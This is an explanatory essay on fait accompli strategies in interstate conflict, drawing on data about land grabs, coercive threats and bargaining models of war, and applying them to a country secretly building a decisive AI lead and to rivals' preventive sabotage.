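# Fait accompli strategies and the danger of a secretly built AI lead

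## What is a fait accompli, and what would one look like in AI?

A fait accompli, French for "accomplished fact", is a gain that one side takes without the other's consent, hoping the other will accept the loss rather than escalate. The usual example is a seizure of land, in which a government sends troops into a disputed district or onto an unguarded island, claims it, and waits to see whether anyone will fight to get it back. Scholars of war long gave the tactic little attention of its own. Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, found only passing references to it in the classic works on bargaining and crisis by Thomas Schelling and his contemporaries. Some writers on AI policy now apply the idea more speculatively, fearing that a country ahead in AI could secretly build a decisive capability and confront its rivals with it once it is finished.

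In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, the political scientist Altman (2018) explains the tactic with the example of a criminal with a gun and a wealthy man with a wallet in his hand. The criminal can shoot the man and take the wallet, or demand it and threaten to shoot. In a fait accompli, he instead snatches it and bets that the man will not attack him to get it back.

Shooting is brute force: taking an outcome by defeating or disarming the defender, whatever the defender chooses to do. Threatening is coercion: obtaining a concession by threatening harm. Strategists also count threats that protect the status quo as coercion, and call them deterrence. Only threats meant to change the status quo, which they call compellence, compete with the fait accompli as a way of gaining something. Snatching is the fait accompli. Altman points out that Russia could have acquired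 Crimea in 2014 by any of the three routes. It could have defeated Ukraine's army and dictated terms, or demanded the peninsula under threat of attack. It chose to take the peninsula and gamble that nobody would fight to recover it.

A robber's threat works only if the victim believes it. A snatcher doesn't need that credibility to take the wallet, though it helps him keep it afterwards. He needs surprise and a correct guess about what the wallet is worth to its owner. Altman therefore considers the tactic viable only when the aims are limited, since a man who lets his wallet go may well fight for his house. *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* (Colas 2022), a US Army officer's study of the same problem, breaks the guess into the probability that the victim goes to war, the probability of winning that war, and the losses if it goes badly.

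### Who has to start the fight

Jackson quotes an old description of the fait accompli by the political scientist Oran Young, "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate". If a victim refuses a coercive demand, the side that made the threat must either carry it out or back down. After a fait accompli, the victim must make the next move. It can accept the loss, or it can try to recover what it lost by firing the first shot or taking some other step towards war.

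Argentina attempted a fait accompli in 1982 and failed. Its military junta landed troops on the Falkland Islands on 2 April, assuming that Britain would probably not try to retake them, according to *The Origins of the South Atlantic War* (Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen, 2001). The first British ships sailed three days later, and Argentina surrendered on 14 June. The war killed 258 people on the British side and 649 Argentines, according to the National Army Museum's *The British Army and the Falklands War*.

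Russia won the bet in Crimea. In late February 2014, troops without insignia seized the parliament building and blocked Ukrainian bases. The Kyiv Independent reports that the soldiers at those bases received no order to shoot. According to Colas, Ukraine lost two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, and suffered one casualty.

Neither result should be treated as typical. Altman counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918, and only the Falklands led to war. Crimea was an unusually easy target. Kofman, Migacheva and colleagues found in *Lessons from Russia's Operations in Crimea and Eastern Ukraine* (2017) that political, historical, geographical and military circumstances all favoured Moscow. Russia also had battalions along the Ukrainian border. According to the Centre for Defence Strategies, Ukraine could either fight an overwhelming force and risk the whole country, or surrender Crimea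 and survive as a state. Russia took the peninsula without making a threat, but its visible ability to use force helped it keep what it had taken. Argentina could not threaten Britain in the same way, and once the British fleet was at sea, the junta had to decide whether to withdraw or fight. It had weeks to negotiate a withdrawal, but Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen conclude that it chose to fight.

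A fait accompli can gain something other than land, and it can happen gradually. Jackson's example of one that involved neither territory nor threats is the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956. His example of a gradual one is what Schelling called salami tactics, a series of moves that are each too small to trigger the defender's commitment to retaliate but together make that commitment less credible. In AI, the gain would be a capability, and it could also come gradually.

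### How a lead in AI could become decisive

Suppose one country or company, the leader, has the most capable AI systems, and a rival, the laggard, is some months behind. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the laggard, and says similar reasoning would apply with the roles reversed. He acknowledges that treating the United States as one actor is a simplification, because private companies there make many of the key decisions about AI.

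A lead of a few months would usually change little. Delaney argues that China is unlikely to lose its standing if Chinese systems always remain nearly as good as American ones. The fear is that one side will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on every rival and keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), as *Counter Considerations on AI Arms Races* notes. Writers on the subject usually connect it with artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every strategically important field.

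A small lead would normally become decisive through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, and the better systems that result speed up the research further. Suppose the laggard is three months behind when the leader hands its research to its AI systems, and the leader's research then runs four times as fast. The laggard reaches the same point three months later, but by then the leader has made a year's worth of progress at the old pace, so the gap between what the two sides' systems can do is four times as wide. Delaney adds that a leader with a large enough gap could interfere with the laggard's AI projects, in which case the laggard might never reach that point, and the leader could go on to build an economic, industrial and finally military advantage. How much faster the research would really go is an open question, and the argument is sensitive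 to the answer.

The laggard's window is the time in which it can still stop or offset the leader's project. The laggard might not notice this window closing. Satellites can photograph an army on a border, but a trained model is a large file of numbers on the developer's computers, and the developer can use it for further research without releasing it. A rival that judged the leader by its public products would then be judging an older system.

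Delaney expects China to notice in time. It has capable intelligence services, American projects are probably not secure enough to keep them out, and an intelligence explosion that takes months or years leaves time to detect and respond to it. He allows that a large algorithmic breakthrough could produce a sudden jump, but thinks this would be surprising given how steady progress has been. Influential people in China also seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods lead to superintelligence, so officials might see the evidence and still not believe that superintelligence is coming. Even a government that knows what the leader has built may not foresee what it will make possible, and may learn only later that it mattered.

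### A victim that will not respond and a victim that cannot

The comparison with land grabs is weaker here. In Altman's data, a land grab is a military deployment that seizes disputed territory with the intention of keeping it. The man whose wallet is snatched in the street could still fight back, and the snatch succeeds because he prefers not to. Altman's definition also depends on the victim still being able to fight back. The gain is limited, the adversary is neither disabled nor destroyed, and the taker wants to avoid a war and has no plan to win one.

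A finished capability is one that is already built and usable when the rival learns of it, so the rival can no longer prevent it. If it is also decisive, the rival's preferences no longer matter, just as a criminal who has secretly emptied the man's revolver does not have to guess whether the man will shoot. Using such a capability to disarm a rival is brute force by the definitions above, but it resembles a fait accompli in that the victim finds out once it is done.

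A victim can often prudently wait and see when the gain is limited. Colas, drawing on Altman's research, notes that a vigorous military response during a land grab is often enough to make it fail, and a victim that lets one go still has its army for the next. A laggard facing a decisive capability would have no later chance to respond, so it would have to act inside the window, when the leader has not yet taken anything and its own evidence about the project is weakest.

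This also limits what the historical record can show. *By fait accompli, not coercion*, Altman's 2017 article, counts 112 land grabs and 13 coerced cessions of territory between 1918 and 2016. In those cases the loser kept some power to respond, so they are good evidence that governments will gamble on a rival's restraint, but much weaker evidence about what governments do when success would remove the rival's ability to resist.

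Altman calls the fait accompli unsuitable for maximalist aims, but one of his non-territorial examples comes close to the AI case. In it, a state completes the next stage of its nuclear programme in defiance of foreign pressure. A new enrichment plant takes nothing from the state's neighbours and doesn't disarm them, and they can still bomb it. But each stage brings the state nearer to a weapon that would make bombing far more dangerous, so a series of limited gains can end in a capability that takes away the other side's options. Delaney describes an AI counterpart in which the leader gradually increases its computing capacity and the size of its training runs, so that no single step prompts the rival to intervene.

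### Three versions in AI

The phrase "AI fait accompli" could describe three quite different events.

*A secretly trained model.* The leader trains a system well ahead of anything its rivals know about, and they learn of it afterwards. This resembles the nuclear stage because nobody can make the leader forget how it built the system, so part of the gain is permanent even if someone destroys the computers. But the laggard has lost only time and warning. It can speed up its own work, sabotage the data centres, or steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Delaney thinks a laggard might reasonably count on following fast by such means, though a shortage of chips could keep it from competing even if it had an identical model.

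In one version, the leader uses its better AI to secure a limited but lasting gain. Its firms might capture a market whose customers then find it hard to switch, or its forces might occupy a disputed reef with autonomous craft before the rival's ships arrive. It might also gain lasting access to a rival's communications network. That becomes a fait accompli only when the victim discovers the access and must decide whether removing it or retaliating is worth the trouble, because until then the victim cannot choose to accept or contest the loss. This version fits Altman's definition almost exactly. AI changes the leader's odds of success and how fast it can act, but the rival must still decide whether the loss is worth a fight, and the leader can misjudge that decision, as Nasser did.

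One form of fait accompli in AI would be a finished capability that disarms the rival. The laggard would learn of it only when the leader could already disable its forces or its AI projects. Doing this to a nuclear power would probably mean defeating its deterrent, which *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* calls "a high bar", even though the post defends sabotage as a policy. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which gives the leader a negligible chance of failing, from an overwhelming one, which also lets it succeed with almost no losses. A leader with only a decisive advantage might decide that disarming its rival was not worth the losses, but the laggard's safety would then depend on the leader's restraint. This version has the least support in the historical cases, and it provides most of the reason for acting early.

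Because one version can lead to another, a laggard that discovered a secretly trained model could not easily tell whether the leader meant to sell subscriptions, seize a reef, or let the model build its successors until nobody else could interfere.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

If a laggard strikes inside its window, it is making a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A preemptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker thinks is imminent. A government that sees enemy bombers fuelling and hits the airfield is acting preemptively. If it bombs a neighbour's half-built reactor because the neighbour might have a weapon in ten years, it is acting preventively, on a forecast about relative power. That forecast could be wrong, and other measures might still change the outcome.

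Writers on AI often blur the distinction between preventive and preemptive attacks. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes MAIM's proponents on a "preventive" response to such bids, while in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* the proponents wrote of "preemptive sabotage". "Preemptive" makes the case for sabotage sound stronger than it is, because it implies that the other side has already begun to attack. A strike on a data centre where a model is still in training is preventive, even if the laggard believes it is urgent. It would become preemptive only if the laggard had reason to think that the leader was about to use a capability it already had. If that capability could disarm the laggard, the laggard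 might by then have nothing left to strike with.

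## How often do states gain by fait accompli rather than by threat?

States gain land far more often by fait accompli than by threat, judging by Altman's totals of 112 land grabs and 13 coerced cessions. In *By fait accompli, not coercion*, he chose territory because he considered it the best single issue for comparing the two methods. Few other gains are as easy for a historian to observe as a change in who holds territory.

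Altman counted a cession as coerced if a state publicly threatened force and the other side then gave up territory, as Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938. Neither total includes attempts to conquer a whole state, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, because Altman classes those as brute force. Each case counts once, so an empty islet counts as much as Crimea, and the totals don't measure how much land changed hands by either method.

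The two totals also treat failure differently: the 112 land grabs include cases where the state soon lost what it had taken, as Argentina lost the Falklands, while the 13 threats include only those that worked. This explains part of the gap, and the figures on who kept the land help to correct for it.

### The count before and after 1945

The accepted manuscript of Altman's article, whose tables break the cases down, runs to 2015 and has 105 land grabs and 12 coerced cessions. The published article runs to 2016 and has 112 and 13. In The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018), the journalist Zachary Keck quotes the published figures for 1945 onward. Subtracting the postwar cases from the totals gives the counts for the earlier period.

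| Period | Land grabs, manuscript | Cessions, manuscript | Land grabs, published | Cessions, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918–1944 | 30 | 11 | 30 | 11 |
| 1945 onward | 75 | 1 | 82 | 2 |
| Total | 105 | 12 | 112 | 13 |

All the cases Altman added between the two versions date from 1945 or later. The published article lists Crimea in 2014 as the most recent land grab, so the extra year cannot explain the seven additions, and he must have revised his list for earlier years. Colas, describing Altman's research, puts the postwar number at 65. The total evidently depends on the version and on what a researcher counts as a land grab. Threats produced only one or two cessions, so the choice between 65 and 82 matters little to the comparison.

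The date makes a much bigger difference to the ratio of seizures to threats. Before 1945, states took land by seizure less than three times as often as by threat. After 1945, the ratio is 75 to 1 in the manuscript and 41 to 1 in the published article. The overall ratio of roughly nine to one combines both periods.

Coerced cessions were also clustered within the earlier period, with nine of the manuscript's twelve happening between 1937 and 1940. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011), a dataset of threats that states made to change the status quo, shows that 1935–39 was the busiest five-year period for such threats. Germany and Japan repeatedly made demands on neighbours such as Czechoslovakia, Poland and China, and in 1939 the Soviet Union threatened Finland and the Baltic states. These targets had good reason to expect an invasion if they refused. The cluster may mean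 that coercing a state out of its territory is very rare outside extraordinary years. It may also mean that coercion works when the threat of outright conquest is believable, in which case it could become common again if large wars of conquest did.

### Retaliation, war and keeping the land

Of the 105 land grabs in the manuscript, 28 were retaliatory. Keck describes these as cases in which the victim immediately tried to retake the land, and he calls the published total slightly misleading because it counts them separately. His objection is fair, because a first seizure and the response to it belong to one quarrel, and a government considering a fait accompli wants to know about first seizures. Without the retaliatory cases, 77 land grabs remain in the manuscript and 84 in the published article. Land grabs still outnumber cessions after this correction. Even if all 28 had happened after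 1945, the published data would have 54 first seizures in that period and two cessions.

The manuscript also records that 28 of the 77 initial land grabs, a little over a third, led to war, the outcome the tactic is meant to avoid. (The number of retaliatory seizures is also 28, by coincidence.) Altman's 2018 slides list 28 separate island seizures, leaving out repeats, and only one war among them. If both counts use the same cases and the same meaning of war, the other 49 or so initial grabs produced about 27 wars, which is more than half. The versions don't match exactly, so this is only a rough estimate, but seizing land on a shared mainland border looks much more likely to lead to war than the average suggests. The slides also list the two occasions on which nuclear powers have fought each other, at Zhenbao Island in 1969 (China and the Soviet Union) and at Kargil in Kashmir in 1999 (Pakistan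 and India). Both conflicts were over small pieces of land.

States seem to have chosen their targets with this risk in mind. Altman's doctoral dissertation at MIT, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical gray area, meaning either an island lying awkwardly between two countries' core territories or a stretch of ambiguous border. Gray areas made land grabs more likely because they made it easier to gain land without provoking war. The low rate of war over islands therefore reflects the places states picked, and the same rate shouldn't be expected when a state seizes something the owner considers vital.

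In the manuscript, the state that seized the land still held it at the end of the dispute in 52 of 105 cases. This is a poor measure of how often faits accomplis succeed, because when a victim retakes the same land, one of the two seizures has to count as a loss, and some of the 52 may be victims recovering what was theirs. A better comparison is between gains that lasted. With cases after 2005 omitted, the taker held the land without interruption for ten years in 42 land grabs and 4 of the 12 coerced cessions, a ratio of more than ten to one. The gap between the two methods is therefore about as large as before when both are held to the same standard. Few of the cessions lasted, probably in part because the Second World War overturned much of what Germany and others had extracted just before it.

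### Does seizing land work better than threatening?

A count of territorial gains can't show how well threats work, because it leaves out the threats that failed. The 13 cessions since 1918 could have come from 13 threats, which would make coercion an excellent method that governments neglect, or from a thousand, which would make it a nearly useless one.

Sechser's data fill part of this gap because he recorded failures as well as successes. He included cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change to the status quo and backed the demand with a threat of force. He kept threats that look insincere in hindsight, since the target could not have known this at the time. He left out cases in which the state had already seized what it was demanding. In 1996, for example, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on the islet of Imia, which Turks call Kardak,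 and each warned the other to drop its claim. Sechser excluded the episode because a target could comply with such a warning by doing nothing.

He found 210 threats between 1918 and 2001. The target complied in full with 87 of them, or 41.4 per cent, so threats in general often work. Of the 210 threats, 123 included territorial demands.

Dividing Altman's 13 cessions by Sechser's 123 territorial threats gives a success rate of about 11 per cent, but this figure is too crude to rely on. The two datasets cover different years. More importantly, Sechser's territorial threats include demands that an opponent withdraw its forces from a disputed area, and a target can meet such a demand without ceding anything. The real success rate of territorial threats is therefore probably higher. A comparable rate for land grabs would also have to include attempts that the defender repelled before the attacker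 had taken the ground.

Even accurate success rates for faits accomplis and threats would not show which method is better, because states choose the method to suit the target, which creates a selection effect. Suppose a government wants two islands, one empty and one with a strong garrison. It lands troops on the empty island and threatens the owner of the garrisoned one. The landing succeeds and the threat fails. A researcher who compared the results would conclude that landing troops works better, but the government could not have done better by swapping the methods.

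Sechser's results show how strong such selection effects might be. Challengers that outspent their targets militarily obtained full compliance 36.2 per cent of the time, while those that spent less obtained it 59.6 per cent of the time. Sechser has argued elsewhere that greater power makes threats less effective, because it raises the target's reputational stakes and so gives it more reason to stand firm. But the same pattern would appear if weak states made threats only when they were nearly sure of winning. He presents these figures as simple pairwise comparisons, not as a substitute for a fuller analysis. A proper test comparing faits accomplis with threats would start from territorial disputes and record what the challenger could have seized or demanded in each one, including the many times it did neither.

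The data on coercion have another gap. Altman counted publicly declared threats, and Sechser left out demands that a state only implied. A private threat that worked at once would leave little trace, and a weaker state might give way before anyone threatened it, so both datasets could miss cases where coercion worked quietly. These missing cases cannot explain the difference in land gains, because about 80 quiet cessions since 1945 would have to be missing to make the published totals equal, and historians would have noticed the borders move. The problem is much more serious for gains that don't move borders.

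The data therefore support the claim that states that gained territory from a rival without conquering it outright nearly always did so by fait accompli, and that after 1945 they hardly ever gained it by threat. They do not support the broader claim that faits accomplis generally work.

### Small seizures and the motives behind them

In later research, Altman found that conquest has changed since 1945 more than it has declined. Large conquests have become rare, but states still seize small areas, especially those with no inhabitants or garrison. He argues that governments are restrained from aggression likely to cause war, but not from changing borders as such.

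He developed this in a book, *Taking Territory* (Cornell University Press, 2026). The book draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice from Dartmouth's Dickey Center, where he was once a postdoctoral fellow. That count covers conquest in general, so it doesn't update the earlier count of 112 land grabs. The book's main conclusion, like that of the earlier work, is that states before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories, while today they more often seize a small area and then try to avoid a war. He also finds that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945.

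Two studies try to explain why states risk war over such small prizes. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) argues that the land's material value or ethnic ties largely cannot explain the escalation of territorial disputes since 1945. In its account, states more often seize territory "to be seen seizing it", and the impulse often comes from officers whose careers benefit. A Vanderbilt University thesis, *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, instead traces land grabs to the government's domestic problems. Its statistical tests found that domestic turbulence makes land grabs more likely, and it argues that leaders who are both at high risk of overthrow and poorly informed about the rival will attempt grabs with a greater risk of escalation. The two explanations are compatible, and the Dickey Center's summary of Altman's book lists image, domestic politics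 and military ambition among the motives.

A colonel who wants to be seen capturing a hill gains nothing if a diplomat obtains it instead. Given these motives, a threat may never have been a serious alternative in some of the 112 cases, and the choice to seize the land may have had little to do with which method was more likely to succeed.

### Can a threat undo a fait accompli?

Threats might matter more after a seizure than before it. A victim can demand the land back and threaten force, hoping to recover it without a war. In *既成事実化への対応策としての強要・強制外交*, a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies on coercion as a response to faits accomplis, Onishi (大西, 2023) asked how often this has worked. Among the 104 threats in Sechser's data from 1946 to 2001, he found ten that aimed to reverse a change that had already happened. He left out coups, which are internal affairs, and seizures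 of hostages or ships, which the captors rarely intend to keep.

| Case | What one side imposed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Buraimi, 1952 | Saudi Arabia occupied an oasis on the border of Oman and Abu Dhabi | Britain retook it by force in 1955 |
| Suez, 1956 | Egypt nationalised the canal | Britain and France attacked, then stopped; Egypt kept it |
| Cuba, 1962 | The Soviet Union installed missiles | The Soviet Union withdrew them |
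| Rann of Kutch, 1965 | Pakistan occupied a disputed post | Fighting, then arbitration in Pakistan's favour |
| Straits of Tiran, 1967 | Egypt closed them to Israel | Israel opened them by war |
| Sinai, 1969 | Israel held land it had captured in 1967 | Egypt fought a war of attrition and failed to recover it |
| Bekaa Valley, 1981 | Syria deployed anti-aircraft missiles in Lebanon | Israel destroyed them in 1982 |
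| Falklands, 1982 | Argentina occupied the islands | Britain retook them |
| Kuwait, 1990 | Iraq invaded and annexed it | A US-led coalition expelled Iraq |
| Badme, 1998 | Eritrea occupied a disputed area | Ethiopia retook it in 1999 |

Only the threat over Cuba succeeded. The other nine all led to armed clashes, and in six of those, force then restored the earlier position. Onishi compares this 10 per cent success rate with 41.4 per cent for Sechser's whole dataset and 33.3 per cent for threats since the Second World War.

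Ten cases is a small sample. If threats against faits accomplis worked a third of the time, ten cases would still include at most one success about one time in ten by chance. Onishi's definition is also wider than Altman's, since he counts a unilateral change however much force it took. Kuwait was a conquest of a whole state, and Israel had captured Sinai by defeating Egypt's army, so both would be brute force on Altman's terms. Dropping them leaves one success in eight. The one success also involved concessions. The United States threatened an attack within 24 hours, but it also accepted a Soviet offer to remove the missiles in return for an end to the blockade, a promise not to invade Cuba and the removal of American missiles from Turkey.

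The explanation gives the finding more weight than its numbers do. In all nine failures, the side that had imposed the change believed that its opponent would not fight, or that it could cope if the opponent did. The first belief appeared in five cases and the second in seven. Nasser was so sure that Britain and France would not use force over Suez that he thought their ultimatum was a bluff. Eritrea's president compared leaving Badme to the sun failing to rise. In at least five of the nine cases, the government had formed its belief before it acted, and later warnings did little to change it.

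Onishi infers that a selection effect is at work here too. Governments that expect a forceful response usually do not attempt a fait accompli, so those that do are the least inclined to believe a threat. The low success rate of threats made afterward therefore reflects only these governments, and it does not show that a clear threat made beforehand would also fail.

A successful seizure can also make it politically harder for a government to give up what it took. The Argentine junta had planned to land on the Falklands, expel the British garrison, withdraw its own troops and negotiate while an international administration ran the islands. But the landing was so popular at home that the head of the junta declared that Argentina would never leave. After that, any compromise threatened the government's survival. Onishi found this effect only at Suez and in the Falklands, and never without one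 of the mistaken or optimistic beliefs, so he cannot tell whether it would make a threat fail by itself.

### Gains other than land

Altman's ratio covers only territory, so it should not serve as a base rate for other kinds of gain. Of Sechser's 210 threats, 99 included a demand that the target change a policy, such as a tariff, the treatment of an ethnic group or a refusal to admit weapons inspectors. A state can seize territory, but it usually needs the other side's cooperation to get a policy change, so threats probably account for a much larger share of such gains. Nobody has made a similar count for all the things that states want from each other.

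Building a new capability is at the opposite extreme, because it takes nothing from anybody. China's construction of artificial islands in the Spratlys is an intermediate case. Altman's slides raise the question of whether land reclamation is coercion at all, and whether it would be better to analyse which side has the stronger unilateral move. A leader training a better AI model is an easier case, because it has no reason to demand anything from the laggard in order to build the model. The ratio of taking to demanding is therefore little help in predicting whether the leader will go ahead. It is more relevant to what the leader might do with the model afterwards, if it wanted a reef or a market.

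The motives for land grabs and secret AI projects also differ. If Altman and Lee are right, states often take land in order to be seen taking it, but a secret project has no audience until somebody reveals it. Their emphasis on military careers may apply better to AI, since the staff of a laboratory or an agency can also gain from pressing ahead when their government would prefer caution, though no one has tested this analogy.

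Onishi's list includes four faits accomplis that were not seizures of land: the nationalised canal, the closed straits, and the missiles in Cuba and Lebanon. Egypt kept the canal, Israel reopened the straits and eventually destroyed the missiles in Lebanon, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba. In each case, as with the land grabs, the other side still had forces it could use to contest the change.

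The Cuban missile crisis comes closest to a capability built in secret. As Sechser describes it, the Soviet Union hoped to complete the missile sites before the United States discovered them, so that American leaders would have to accept the result, but the Americans found out too early. Onishi excludes demands to stop a change still in progress, but counts Cuba because the missiles were already there. By Sechser's description, the fait accompli was unfinished when the United States made its threat, so the number of completed faits accomplis reversed by a threat falls from one to zero. A single crisis can't establish that threats work before completion and fail after it. Governments that tried to finish nuclear weapons in secret offer more cases, and their rivals' choice between threatening, attacking and waiting is much closer to the one a laggard would face in AI.

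## Why would a state act first instead of bargaining?

States that have gained land from a rival since 1918 have usually seized it rather than obtained it by threat. This is surprising because a seizure risks a war and a demand looks safer. If an owner agreed that it would lose an island anyway, it could hand the island over without a fight. Political scientists explain such failures to reach a deal with the bargaining model of war, which treats war as a breakdown in negotiations between two sides that could both have done better by a deal. According to Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, this model began to displace the older picture of war as a pursuit of victory in the mid-1990s and has now replaced it in widely used textbooks.

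### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out the standard bargaining model. Two states dispute a stake of size 1, such as a strip of land. The challenger holds some share of it and the defender holds the rest. If they fight, the challenger wins the whole strip with probability p, and otherwise the defender wins it. Fighting costs the challenger c and the defender d, measured in the same units as the land. On average, war is worth p − c to the challenger and 1 − p − d to the defender.

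Suppose the two states are evenly matched, so that p is 0.5, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 0.4 to each, so the challenger would rather fight than accept less than 0.4, and the defender would rather let the challenger have up to 0.6 than fight. Any division that gives the challenger between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. It runs from p − c to p + d, so it exists whenever either side would lose anything by fighting.

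States weigh the losses from a fight against the value of what they are fighting over. If an island means little to its owner, even a skirmish that kills few soldiers is a large loss by comparison. A challenger therefore has to judge how much the defender values the land as well as how strong its army is.

If the range always exists, something must stop governments from finding a deal inside it. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes, such as the throne of Spain in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War, explain much, because states can usually add money or concessions on another matter. He thinks two other mechanisms are more important. The first is that governments have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and reasons to hide or exaggerate both. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would prefer to war fails because one side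 will be able and tempted to break it later. Within a country, a court could enforce such a deal.

### Guessing what the defender will tolerate

Fearon explains the effect of private information with a model of a fait accompli. The challenger takes whatever share it likes, and the defender either accepts the new division or goes to war. If the challenger knows the defender's cost of war, it takes exactly p + d, which is 0.6 in the example, and the defender accepts the division without going to war.

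Now suppose the challenger knows only that the defender's cost of war is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Taking the strip up to 0.5 is safe, because no defender would fight over that. Each further 0.01 raises the chance of war by five percentage points. Under Fearon's formula, the best grab is 0.55, which carries a 25 per cent chance of war. On average, it gains the challenger only 0.0125 more than the safe grab, so a rational government could run that risk for about one per cent of the prize.

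The defender cannot remove the risk by stating its limits. Every defender wants the challenger to take less, so even one that would not fight has reason to say it will, and the challenger learns nothing from the statement. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but three days earlier Germany's secretary of state had written that some "blustering" was certain to come from St Petersburg. A signal is informative only if a bluffer would not want to send it. Mobilising an army is one example, but signals of this kind can themselves cause a war.

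This helps explain why seizures sometimes lead to war, but it does not explain why a state would seize land instead of demanding it, because the two are the same move in Fearon's model. He calls the challenger's choice a fait accompli in one sentence and a demand in the next.

### When taking beats asking

*A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016), by the political scientist Ahmer Tarar, adds the option to seize to the bargaining model, so a challenger can negotiate, go to war, or simply take what it wants. Tarar explains that the challenger might seize because the defender doesn't know how easy that would be, or because the challenger gains by moving before the defender prepares.

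The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the argument and are not Tarar's. The odds and costs of war are the same as before. The challenger holds 0.3 of the strip, less than its war value of 0.4, so it could credibly threaten to fight for more. A surprise landing would cost it 0.05. Since the defender tolerates any share up to 0.6, the challenger would take 0.6 and net 0.55. If the defender had warning, it would garrison the land, and a landing would then cost the challenger 0.35 and net only 0.25, less than it already has. The challenger could still threaten war, but the defender could avoid one by conceding a share of 0.4.

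| What happens | Challenger, after costs | Defender, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Surprise seizure | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Seizure against a garrison | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| War | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Garrison, then a deal at the challenger's war value | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Concession of 0.25 in advance | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The table leaves out the price of the garrison. Surprise is worth 0.15 to the challenger, the difference between 0.55 and 0.40.

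Conceding 0.25 in advance would leave the challenger exactly as well off as a surprise seizure would. It would leave the defender 0.05 better off, because nobody would have to pay for the landing. The deal would also last, since a challenger that held 0.55 would spend as much on seizing the last 0.05 as that land was worth.

To get this concession, however, the challenger would have to tell the defender that the land was easy to seize. A defender that believed this could send a garrison, concede 0.1 instead of 0.25, and keep 0.6 of the strip instead of 0.45. The defender might promise not to send one, but it would gain 0.15 by breaking the promise. Jackson, summarising Tarar's argument in War on the Rocks, described this as a commitment problem in which the challenger does not trust the defender not to make preparations that would prevent the seizure or make it harder. The challenger therefore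 says nothing and lands its troops.

The result depends on the garrison being cheap. If it cost the defender more than 0.15, the defender would rather concede the 0.25, and the challenger could safely ask for it. The result also depends on the defender not guarding everything permanently, which would prevent surprise but would cost money every year. Powell (2006) identifies the cost of deterrence as a cause of conflict in its own right, since a state may compare it with the expected cost of trying to eliminate the threat.

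The example also assumes that the defender sets the terms in negotiations. If the two sides split the difference at 0.5 instead, surprise is worth only 0.05. A seizure is valuable partly because it reverses their positions. In negotiations, the defender only has to offer the challenger enough to keep it from starting a war, which is 0.4. After a seizure, the defender would have to start the war, so the challenger can keep 0.6, the most the defender would give up without fighting.

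Tarar's explanation from uncertainty applies even when the defender has no time to prepare. Suppose that no garrison could arrive in time and that the defender cannot tell whether a landing would cost the challenger 0.05 or 0.35. Conceding 0.25 would be enough in either case, but if the cost were high, 0.1 would be enough and the defender would have given away 0.15 more than it needed to. The defender should make the larger concession only if it thinks the chance of a low cost is above 75 per cent. If it puts the chance at 70 per cent, it does better on average by offering 0.1, even though it will then usually lose the land. The challenger could say that its cost was low, but it would say the same if its cost were high.

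Both problems appear in Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, although Japan started a full war rather than making a limited seizure. Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and they refused any real compromise over Korea and Manchuria during a series of proposals in 1903. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's, and nearly all historians who have closely studied the case agree that Japan would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army, and Japan could have reduced its chances of winning by revealing its war plans.

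### Why threats seldom win land

Altman offered four explanations for why coerced gains are rare in his data. One is that a state that makes a demand loses surprise, because the owner learns which island to reinforce. This is close to Tarar's point about preparation. The other three concern what an owner can learn from a threat.

A state may act first because its threats would not be credible enough. Any state can say it will fight for a district, so persuading the owner to sign it away may take a mobilisation so large that the challenger might as well use it to seize the land. A threat may also make the challenger look irresolute, because the owner can reason that a government willing to fight would already have taken the district. This belief could reinforce itself, because if the most determined states seize land and only the less determined make demands, owners are right to treat a demand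 as a sign of weakness. Determined states then have another reason not to make one.

Victims may also prefer to make the challenger prove that it will act. If a challenger demands an island and the worst it would do is seize it, the owner risks little by refusing. The owner keeps the island if the threat was a bluff, and can still decide not to fight if it was not. But when the challenger threatens to conquer the whole country, an owner that waits for proof may lose everything. This fits the cluster of coerced cessions between 1937 and 1940, when threats of conquest were believable.

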